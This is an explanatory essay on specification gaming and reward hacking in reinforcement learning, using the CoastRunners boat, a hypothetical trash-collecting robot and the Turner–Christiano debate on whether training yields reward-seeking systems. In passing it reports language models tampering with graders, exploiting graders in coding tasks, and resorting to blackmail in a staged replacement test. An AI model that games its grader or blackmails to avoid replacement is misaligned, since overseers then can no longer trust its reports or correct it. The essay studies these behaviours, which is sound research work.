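# When specification gaming counts as evidence against reward-maximisation models of training

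## Reinforcement learning and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, since 2019, language models. Sometimes the system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming.

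People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend, often predict what training will produce by asking which behaviour would earn the most reward. It is not obvious whether cases of specification gaming support this way of predicting or count against it. Explaining why requires some detail about how the training works.

### How reward changes a policy

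The system in training is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. It acts as a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The situation, or state, is the current temperature, say 65°F. The possible actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater roughly at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, heating a cold room leads to more reward than leaving it cold, so the learning algorithm makes that choice more probable.

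The *grader* is whatever scores the behaviour. It may be a line of code, a game's score counter, a program that runs tests, a second neural network or a person watching a screen. The *specified reward* is the number the training code computes for a behaviour, by a method the designers fixed before they saw the behaviour. A *training run* repeats a loop thousands of times or more. In each loop, the policy acts, the grader scores the result, and the learning algorithm changes the parameters a little.

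In the family of algorithms that made reinforcement popular for language models, the change of parameters follows from a single equation, the policy gradient. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\tau$ for one complete attempt at the task, $R(\tau)$ for the total reward of that attempt, and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward that the policy earns over all the attempts it might make. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right].$$

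The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises average reward fastest. On the right, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over attempts by the current policy. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ it took in state $s_t$, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction that makes this action more probable in that state. The reward multiplies that direction, so a larger positive reward pushes the policy harder towards the actions of that attempt, and a negative reward pushes it away from them.

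The logarithm corrects for how often the policy samples each action. Common actions appear more often in the average, so an update that used the gradient of the raw probability $p$ would give them extra weight. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, which cancels that extra weight. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) credits this step to a 1992 paper by Williams.

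The chance of a given attempt also depends on how the world responds to each action, but the parameters do not appear in that part, so it drops out of the gradient. The algorithm can therefore treat the world as an unknown source of samples, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. It can treat the grader in much the same way, because the update uses only the score and not how it was produced. A score of twelve has the same weight in the update whether it came from a bug or from skill.

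A toy case with invented numbers shows the equation at work. Suppose a boat can either race, for 10 points, or circle, for 12, and that the policy circles with probability 0.1. Let one parameter set that probability through the standard logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.9 for circling and −0.1 for racing, and the average comes to

$$0.1 \times 12 \times 0.9 \;-\; 0.9 \times 10 \times 0.1 = 0.18.$$

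The result is positive, so the next policy circles slightly more often. If the policy circles only once in ten thousand attempts, the same two-point advantage gives a gradient of about 0.0002. Training therefore barely reinforces a behaviour that the policy almost never produces, however well it would score, and does not directly reinforce one that never occurs in the sampled attempts.

In practice, algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the batch's average reward, from the reward. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the updates less noisy without changing their expected direction. Training therefore makes an attempt's actions more probable when the attempt scores above the baseline.

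### Language models learn from text first

Unlike the thermostat, a language model does not start reinforcement with random behaviour, and this matters a good deal for what one can infer from what it does. Developers first train the network to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, involves no grader and produces a system that continues text. When Lambert gave a large pretrained model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the right name and then produced scraps of web pages. Developers usually then train the model on examples of questions with good answers before they apply reinforcement.

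In the reinforcement stage, an action is usually a whole answer, and the grader gives it one score. For taste and helpfulness, the grader is often a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For mathematics and code, it can be a program that checks the result. Many runs train the policy to increase the grader's score minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. Developers of models trained for step-by-step reasoning often omit this penalty.

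Pretraining can use far more computation than reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that made checkable rewards popular, Lambert gives 2.8 million processor hours for pretraining the underlying model and 147,000 for reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning's share has since grown. An odd habit in a finished language model may therefore come from the pretraining text rather than from any reward.

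### The boat that circled for points

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI researchers trained on the game's score. The team had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

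This is the standard example of *specification gaming*, behaviour that scores well on the stated measure without doing what the designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time they published *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead. In another, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to grasp it.

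None of these results follows from the reward alone. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. They also describe a benchmark in the strategy game StarCraft II, whose designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Because some units regrow their shields, the agents learned to hold off from killing them, let the shields recover and then shoot at them again. Predicting this behaviour would have required considering the regrowing shields as well as the reward.

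Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted. In its second game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which shocked expert players and proved pivotal. Reinforcement learning helped produce that move too, but AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so the move counts as creative. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to separate gaming from creativity.

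### Gaming, tampering and "reward hacking"

A system can also get a high score by interfering with the process that computes it, which is called *reward tampering*. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) distinguished this from gaming, which leaves that process intact. It listed the places where tampering could happen: the human feedback that trains a reward model, the observations the model scores, the model's code, and the memory that holds the resulting reward. Its example was Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. The paper called the examples of tampering known at the time somewhat contrived. Researchers have since produced tampering by language models in controlled experiments designed to elicit it, according to *Pressure, Context, and Machine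 Self-Control* (2026).

The phrase "reward hacking" has covered more than one kind of behaviour since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) put it into general use. One of that paper's examples is a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and therefore shuts its eyes. Another is a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Usage still varies. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing, while the history in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* applies "reward hacking" even to a staged test in which models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

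The narrower terms are worth distinguishing because the behaviours they describe raise different questions about what training did. Anyone who knew the rules of CoastRunners could have worked out in advance that circling earns more reward than racing. With tampering, "the reward" is ambiguous, because it may mean the number the untouched code would have computed or the number that ended up in memory. A system can do very well on one and badly on the other.

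Other cases are unclear. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system whose task is to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give good directions, or it could nudge users towards destinations that are easier to reach. Nudging changes the preferences that define success, but it is hard to say where giving directions ends and tampering with preferences begins.

### A formal condition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Take two reward functions, the *proxy* that the training code uses and the *true* reward that captures what the designers want. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

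$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi),$$

where $J$ is again average reward. Some change of policy, in other words, raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. For the boat, $\pi$ finishes the race and $\pi'$ circles in the lagoon.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it alone, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, then scores 0.5 on both measures, while always cleaning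 only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy score.

That is an instance of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may randomise freely, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only when both rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Almost every proxy that anyone would use is therefore hackable, so calling a proxy hackable predicts rather little. The definition does not depend on whether a learning algorithm would ever move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, and Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies in nine settings and got reward hacking in five.

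### A failure for the designers only

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways to look at specification gaming. For someone developing learning algorithms, an exploit is a good sign because the agent has found a new way to achieve the objective it was given. For someone who wants the blocks stacked, the exploit is a problem, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the algorithm.

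The boat fits this description well. Circling earned more points than racing, and the agent learned to circle, as the policy gradient would lead us to expect once it had found the lagoon. OpenAI's account does not establish that circling was the best possible score, so the case cannot show that training reached a maximum. But the designers' mistake was about what the score measured. If "training maximises reward" is a theory (the phrase has more than one meaning), this case modestly supports it, even though it is the most famous example of training gone wrong.

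An agent can also behave badly when the reward function is correct. Leike and colleagues call this a *reward-result gap*, which can arise when the agent explores too little or training stalls. Such an agent disappoints its designers and also does poorly on the specified reward. Its behaviour may still look much like the boat's, so behaviour alone may not show which other cases called specification gaming are really like the boat.

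## Four claims called reward maximisation

"Training maximises reward" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Part of the confusion comes from introductions to the field. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, quotes the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which defines the subject as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This is harmless as the definition of a problem, that of finding a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible. It leaves open whether any method solves the problem, and what goes on inside a policy that does. Turner, who wrote a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, admits to having read more into such sentences and thinks that many experts still do.

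### The training claim

The *training claim* is that training updates tend to raise expected specified reward on the data the policy generates. In the notation of the policy gradient, $J(\theta)$ is that expected reward. One update moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta + \alpha g$, where $g$ is an estimate of the gradient from a batch of attempts and $\alpha$, the step size, is a small positive number. If the estimate is right on average, then

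$$\mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta + \alpha g)\right] = J(\theta) + \alpha \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2 + O(\alpha^2).$$

The middle term on the right is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. The last term shrinks faster than the middle term as the step size falls, so a small enough step raises expected reward unless the gradient is zero.

This makes the training claim close to a mathematical truth. The only empirical question is whether a real run meets the conditions, since practical algorithms take sizeable steps and often reuse data from slightly older policies. If the run also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the equation applies to the score minus the penalty, and the score itself may fall.

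The claim rules out little. If it is true, expected reward on the training tasks can't keep falling while the algorithm works as described, but the policy can stop improving at any level, and nothing follows about situations outside training. Everyone who uses a policy gradient relies on this claim, including people who reject the other three. Turner, for example, describes reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

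### The performance claim

The *performance claim* is that the trained policy scores near the maximum of the specified reward under training conditions. To make it exact, one has to name a tolerance $\varepsilon$ beforehand:

$$J(\pi_{\text{trained}}) \;\ge\; \max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \varepsilon,$$

where the maximum covers every policy that the network could carry out. This is an empirical claim, and it forbids the existence of a much better policy. Anyone who can produce one has refuted it. Confirming it is harder, because that takes an upper limit on what any policy could earn. A game with a known perfect score has such a limit, but most tasks do not. Textbook language invites this reading: one survey that Turner quotes gives the agent the job of finding a policy that maximises "some long-run measure of reinforcement", and it is easy to slide from having the job to having done it.

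A small example shows that the training claim can hold at every step while the performance claim fails. A machine has two switches. It earns 1 if it leaves both off, 2 if it turns both on, and 0 if it turns on only one. The policy turns on the first switch with probability $p$ and the second, independently, with probability $q$, so

$$J = (1-p)(1-q) + 2pq, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 3q - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q} = 3p - 1.$$

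Suppose both probabilities start at 0.2. Both derivatives are then negative, so training lowers both probabilities, which makes the derivatives more negative still. Expected reward climbs from 0.72 towards 1, which is half the maximum. The policy had experienced the better behaviour, since it turned on both switches in 4% of its first attempts, but turning on one switch raises expected reward only if the other is on often enough.

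Real training runs can also fail to find a policy that earns high reward. In 2016 Reddy, Celani and colleagues trained a simulated glider to gain height in rising air, in flights of two and a half minutes. With the obvious reward, the altitude gained by the end of the flight with a large penalty for touching the ground, the glider failed to learn. Learning worked best with a reward, given every second, that combined the speed and acceleration of the upward wind, and the glider then learned to spiral upwards. This policy would also have earned much of the altitude reward, but training on that reward had not found it.

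### What the convergence theorems assume

There are theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, and they may seem to close this gap. The simplest concerns *value iteration*, an algorithm that keeps a table with one number for every state, its estimate of the reward still to come. In each sweep it recalculates every entry:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_k(s') \Big].$$

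Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty sweeps reduce an error of 100 to about 0.5. After enough sweeps, choosing the action that looks best according to the table is optimal.

The guarantee depends on the maximum over $a$. The algorithm evaluates every action in every state, using a given model of where each one leads. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, works without such a model. It keeps a value for every state-action pair and updates these values from experience. They also converge to the optimal values, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

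Turner illustrates this condition with a drug on the other side of the world that would produce an enormous reward. Value iteration passes the value of that distant state back to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, until the best policy from here is to travel across the world and take the drug. People's learning need not lead them to do this, because they never try everything. An AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects real systems not to explore that way. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to them, "even in spirit".

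That seems too strong for training in simulation, where a boat can crash a million times without real damage, but the condition is still hard to meet there. A language model that picks one of 100,000 word fragments a thousand times in a row has $10^{5000}$ possible answers, and no training run will try more than a tiny fraction of them. Large networks also violate a different assumption, because they have no separate table entry for each situation, so a change that improves one answer alters others. For these networks, policy gradient training is generally guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, as it did with the two switches. A learner that stored a separate value for each of the four switch settings and kept trying all four would have found the reward of 2.

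Meeting the condition can reduce reward. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 if it falls, and one time in ten it takes a random action. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the random actions sometimes send the agent over. A related algorithm that accounts for the random actions learns a longer path and earns more during training. So even where a convergence theorem holds, the policy that is optimal in the theorem's sense may not be the one that scores highest under training conditions.

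### The motive claim

The *motive claim* is that the trained system chooses actions because it expects them to be rewarded. Turner offers a behavioural test for something close to this. A "reward optimizer" is an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Such an agent need not contain an explicit representation of reward, so the definition is slightly wider than the motive claim, which requires an expectation. But the test illustrates the motive claim's prediction that a system with this motive should change its behaviour once it has good evidence that the grader rewards something else.

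The claim is empirical for trained systems but true by definition for certain idealised agents, which are the starting point for some of the best-known alignment arguments. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer could run, always picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill its makers and seize control of its reward signal, unless they gave it something like a constant reward. That conclusion applies to a trained network only if training produces something close to AIXI, and Turner knows of no real-world training that does.

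The thermostat described earlier shows that a policy can perform well without being motivated by reward. A policy that turns the heater on below 70°F and off above that may earn the maximum reward, but it only compares two temperatures. It contains no expectations about reward or anything else.

Language models are less simple, but a similar gap can appear in them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned by reinforcement to exploit its graders. On its interpretation, the model acquired many context-dependent tricks and a slight tendency to prefer them to honest attempts, but no general disposition. The paper also describes the model as seeking "success / reward" where this is fairly easy, so its account does not exclude the motive altogether. It shows that a great deal of rewarded exploitation can come with a weak and patchy motive,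 if there is one at all. Whether selection by reward nevertheless makes such a motive likely is a separate question.

### The forecasting rule

Much everyday reasoning about training needs none of these claims in full. It uses a *forecasting rule*, which is to predict what training will produce by asking which behaviour would score highest. As a method, the rule is neither true nor false, though it can have a good or bad record. The rule alone rules out no outcome, but each forecast made with it names a behaviour and so excludes the lower-scoring alternatives.

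Reward designers work this way when they search a reward for loopholes before a run, as textbooks teach them to. The usual advice for a chess program is to reward it only for winning, since a program also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them and lose the game. Turner keeps a weaker version of the rule, arguing that it is still useful to ask which policies would score highest, mainly to generate possible failures, but that one should then check whether the learning process could plausibly produce each of them.

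The forecasting rule can fail even if the motive claim is true. A model that tries to please its grader, but wrongly believes that the grader prefers long answers, will write long answers. The rule predicts short ones because it is applied to the grader's actual preferences. Further training might correct the mistake, but it might not if the model never produces a short answer for the grader to score. The rule can also succeed when the motive is absent, as it does with the thermostat.

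The forecasting rule is limited because it considers only the grader and the task. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems, with 26 types of exploit, that the research group built to study how models learn to cheat. The group found it harder than expected to get models to cheat through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily carry a tendency to exploit from one coding problem to another. In experiments with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, GPT-OSS models carried the tendency over much more readily. The highest-scoring behaviour on a given problem is the same for both families, so the rule cannot predict a difference between them. The difficulty with reinforcement learning also counts against the performance claim, but only if the exploits would have scored higher than what the models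 did instead.

### Maximising some reward or other

After a surprising result, someone can still defend the phrase "reward maximisation" by saying that the system must have been maximising *some* reward, even if it wasn't the one the designers wrote. This is always true, and the proof takes two lines. Take any policy $\pi$ and any task that lasts $T$ steps.

1. Let every action in every state earn the same reward $c$. Every policy then earns $cT$, so no policy earns more than $\pi$, and $\pi$ is optimal.
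2. Let $\pi$ be deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state, and let an action earn 1 if it is the one $\pi$ would take and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi$ earns $T$, which is the most that any policy could earn, so $\pi$ is optimal.

Under the second claim, the CoastRunners agent maximised a reward for circling in the lagoon. If it had finished the race, or driven into a wall and stayed there, it would have maximised some other reward instead.

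The problem is familiar from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the condition is that in every state $s$, for every alternative action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s, a) \big]\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; 0,$$

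where $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from state $s'$ onwards. In words, the policy's own action must lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere makes every $V^{\pi}(s')$ zero and satisfies the condition for any policy.

Ng and Russell call having many solutions "degeneracy", and they suggest heuristics for choosing among them. One is to prefer the reward that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from other policies. Another, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes, is a penalty that favours rewards that are zero in almost every state. These heuristics may be sensible, but they come from the investigator, not from the observed behaviour.

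All this assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, and the ambiguity gets worse. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which maps a reward function to a policy and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish whether a boat is pursuing points skilfully or pursuing a win in the race extremely badly.

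Preferring simpler explanations of behaviour does not rule out uninformative ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. Some uninformative pairs need little more information than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations available. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards. Another combines a reward for doing what the policy does with a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest reward.

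Simplicity cannot even settle whether an agent is for or against something. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back before it acts, leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. These results hold for any reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the explanation people would find plausible is more complex than the uninformative ones.

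Watching the agent in more environments can remove some of the ambiguity if the agent is optimal, but it may not help if the agent's rationality is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers a reward from behaviour must add assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation.

The ambiguity matters most when circumstances change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* that rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well may lead to different policies in a new setting. If the boat were moved to a course with no lagoon, we would expect a newly trained agent to look for targets elsewhere if the reward was for points, and to circle in open water if it was for turning in circles. If the reward was constant, we couldn't predict what the agent would do. The claim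 that the agent maximises some reward is compatible with all three, so it doesn't help explain the boat's original behaviour or predict its behaviour on the new course.

Reward maximisation therefore has content only if the reward is defined independently of the behaviour. This is a serious obstacle for people, because nobody has written down their rewards. It is usually manageable for an artificial system, because the designers wrote the reward into the training code before the run began. If the grader is a reward model, they can keep a copy of it, and if it is a person, they can at least settle the instructions. They also need to decide in advance which number counts as the reward if the system tampers with the grader. If they decide afterwards, based on which number the system did well on, the claim becomes empty again.

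Fixing the specified reward is enough to make the training and performance claims testable and to give the forecasting rule a basis for predictions. The motive claim needs more, because the training code doesn't record what the system expects its grader to reward. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe therefore returns for this claim, and the way around it is to change what the system believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

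The boat looks rather different against each reading:

| Reading | What would have counted against it | What the boat shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training claim | Expected game score falling as training went on | Modest support. The agent ended with a score 20% above the human average. |
| Performance claim | A policy that earns far more than circling in the lagoon | Undecided. Circling beats finishing the course, but the highest possible score is unknown. |
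| Motive claim | An agent that goes on circling despite good evidence that the targets no longer pay | Nothing either way. A learned routine and a pursuit of points would produce the same laps. |
| Forecasting rule | A trained agent that races although circling pays more | A success in hindsight. The designers expected racing, and a correct forecast needed the layout of the lagoon as well as the scoring rule. |
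| "It maximises some reward" | Nothing | It fits, and would have fitted racing or sinking equally well. |

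## Whether selecting for reward produces a system that seeks reward

The thermostat can earn the maximum reward without expecting any. Many alignment researchers nevertheless think that training will push capable systems towards choosing actions because they expect them to be rewarded. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training favours behaviour that scores well.
2. A system that chooses by expected reward scores at least as well as a system with any other motive, and better where the task and the reward come apart.
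3. So training will tend to produce systems that choose by expected reward.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system that understands the world well will tend to perform better by choosing actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore usually expects training to select for reward-seeking over time.

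In an example from Turner's essay, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Suppose, to add invented details, that the trainer watches through a camera, that the can is out of view in 5 of 100 rooms, and that each success the trainer sees earns a reward of 1. A robot that only wants the trash in the can drops it in without moving the can, so it earns nothing in those five rooms and averages 0.95. A robot that chooses by expected reward first moves the can into view and averages 1.

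Almost by definition, no motive scores higher than seeking reward, but only if the system's beliefs about the grader are accurate and working out what the grader will reward takes no computation. A real network has limited computation, so a habit that produces the same action without the calculation may do better overall. Christiano allowed for this when he noted that a collection of heuristics might be faster or simpler than a policy that represents reward.

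Meeting both conditions isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Training must also be able to reach the reward-seeking system through a series of small changes to the initial policy, and it must not reach another high-scoring system first. Turner's objections are mostly about these two further requirements.

### Selecting for whatever accompanies reward

Suppose an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner argues that selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies reward in training. If training rewards putting trash away, then on his argument agents that seek reward have no advantage over agents that simply want to put trash away.

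He makes a similar point about why a robot would start to think about reward at all. If it puts trash away in a room with blue walls, one could equally ask why it doesn't learn to do so for the sake of the walls.

The comparison with the walls is weaker than it looks. Moving the robot to a green room separates blue walls from reward, but no change of room can separate reward from itself. Varied training can therefore eliminate many rival motives while leaving reward-seeking in place. Turner's essay concedes something close to this when it says that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward in mazes and sonnets alike, while reinforcing the skills for each task only in that task. His objection is strongest where the task and the reward never separate in training, and the hidden trash cans show how easily they can separate.

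### The evolution analogy

Turner also argues that the inference from selection fails for evolution. Natural selection favoured creatures with high inclusive genetic fitness, meaning those that passed on many copies of their genes, directly or through relatives. But it didn't produce creatures that aim at inclusive genetic fitness. So selecting for something, including reward, does not imply getting a system that pursues it.

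This counterexample refutes the view that selection *always* produces the corresponding motive. The argument above is only that selection tends to do so, and one counterexample can't establish how strong that tendency is. Christiano also thought people were closer to the target than Turner allowed, because they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and he expected further selection to strengthen that desire.

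I think a more important difference is that, for almost all of evolutionary history, selection had no fitness-seekers to favour. No animal could have aimed at genetic fitness because none had the concept of a gene. A language model, by contrast, has usually read about reward before anyone grades its first answer. Evolution is therefore decent evidence about a robot that knows nothing of its own training, but much weaker evidence about a language model.

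People often confuse this comparison with a second one, between people and their brains' reward systems. Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, pointed out that people learn during their lives from a complicated mix involving hunger, sex and friendship, which has little to do with genetic fitness as such. Turner thinks people mostly come to care about things like their friends and dogs, with a weaker desire for reward itself, and he expects something similar of intelligent agents trained by reinforcement. Christiano considered this comparison weak evidence too, because human brains do much besides searching for policies that earn reward.

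### Reinforcing thoughts that have not occurred

Turner's most distinctive objection is that an update strengthens the routines that led to the action. When the trainer presses the button after the robot picks up trash, those are the routines that were processing trash, cans and the movements of its arm. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button if it later discovered that the button causes these updates. Earlier updates strengthened its tendency to put trash away, and none strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of updates.

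His other example is a person eating pizza with friends. If the person was thinking about the friends and how near the shop was, the pleasure reinforces those thoughts. If the person was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the pleasure reinforces acting for reward, and enough such episodes could produce someone who cares about little besides reward. On this account, reward-seeking develops most directly from decisions that reward already motivates.

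The first version of the essay went further, claiming that agents that don't think about reward before they get it will not become reward optimizers, because there are no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. In November 2022 Turner replaced this with the weaker claim that a network might contain a prediction of reward that plays no part in its decisions, and that training might connect that prediction to its actions, but that this is only one of many ways its values could develop.

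A disagreement in the comments shows why the change matters. Wei Dai had imagined an agent that receives its reward as an input and eventually considers trying to increase it. Dai suggested that even if the agent at first decided against this, training would favour a small change that reversed that decision. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, replied that a policy gradient cannot look ahead, so it cannot favour a choice that the agent never tries. Matthew Gray, who writes as Vaniver, disputed this and argued that the gradient would favour caring more about reward.

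A small calculation shows when each of them is right. Let $h(a)$ measure how strongly habit favours action $a$, and let $\hat r(a)$ be the reward that the network predicts for it. Add a connection of strength $w$ from the prediction to the choice, so that

$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\big(h(a) + w\,\hat r(a)\big).$$

At $w = 0$ the prediction has no influence on what the robot does. The policy gradient for this connection is

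$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\hat r(a),\, R(a)\big),$$

the covariance, over the actions that the robot currently takes, between predicted and actual reward. It is positive if the actions with higher predictions also tend to earn more.

Suppose that in one of the rooms where the can is out of view, the robot happens to move the can into view one time in ten, which earns 1, and otherwise drops the trash straight in, which earns 0. It predicts 0.8 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. The covariance is then 0.054, so training strengthens the connection even though no decision has yet depended on predicted reward. This supports Gray. If the robot never moves the can, the covariance is zero, as we would expect from Pope's reply.

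The covariance is also zero if the robot *always* moves the can, which supports Turner's argument. Training similarly strengthens any other signal in the network that accompanies reward. A signal that is 1 when the robot moves the can into view and 0 otherwise has a covariance of 0.09, which is larger than the one for predicted reward. If that signal becomes strong enough to determine the robot's behaviour, the behaviour stops varying and training can no longer develop a reward motive. Turner calls this gradient starvation, and he expects simple motives that training establishes early to prevent reward-seeking in this way.

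Real networks don't have a single connection for each motive, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. They do suggest that whether selecting for reward produces a reward-seeking system depends on how varied the training is. A good prediction of reward is useful in every task, including solving a maze or writing a sonnet, where the signal about the can is useless.

### How often the task and the reward differ

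Christiano's main reply was that Turner gave too little weight to the score itself. If model A scores better than model B, Christiano argued, that is a strong prima facie reason to expect training to produce A. He agreed that this is not a theorem and that training generally won't find an optimal policy. But he wanted to know which failures Turner had in mind, and why they would favour a system that pursues the task.

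Christiano doubted that limited exploration was the answer. He argued that it could explain why an agent never discovers that it can seize the reward button, but not why the agent would learn to pursue the task instead of the reward, unless the two agree perfectly in practice. He called this "an extremely strong condition". People make mistakes when they grade, and cameras miss things, so a system will encounter differences between task and reward during ordinary work.

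Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, made this more precise. He found Turner's account plausible if the task and the reward agree almost perfectly except in drastic cases, such as an AI taking control of its reward, but less plausible if they constantly differ in small ways. A model that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by considering which answer the rater will like. Byrnes replied that a slightly higher score need not be decisive, because training methods often include other pressures, such as penalties that favour some policies regardless of reward.

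Turner replied to Christiano that a higher score gives a reason why something should happen but doesn't explain what would cause it to happen. His example was an agent that learns to turn right in a maze when the exit is on the right, but not when a wall is there. The agent must distinguish exits from walls to do this, so there is reason to expect training to build that distinction into the network. Turner saw no comparable reason to expect the network to represent the location in computer memory where the reward is stored.

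I find this convincing for the maze but much less so for a model that people rate. The rater's preferences help determine which answer earns reward, much as the wall's position determines which turn does. Training therefore favours representing those preferences for a reason similar to why it favours representing the wall's position. A model that uses its representation of the rater's preferences to choose answers is seeking reward in the sense that matters for the motive claim, even if it is not pursuing any number in a computer's memory.

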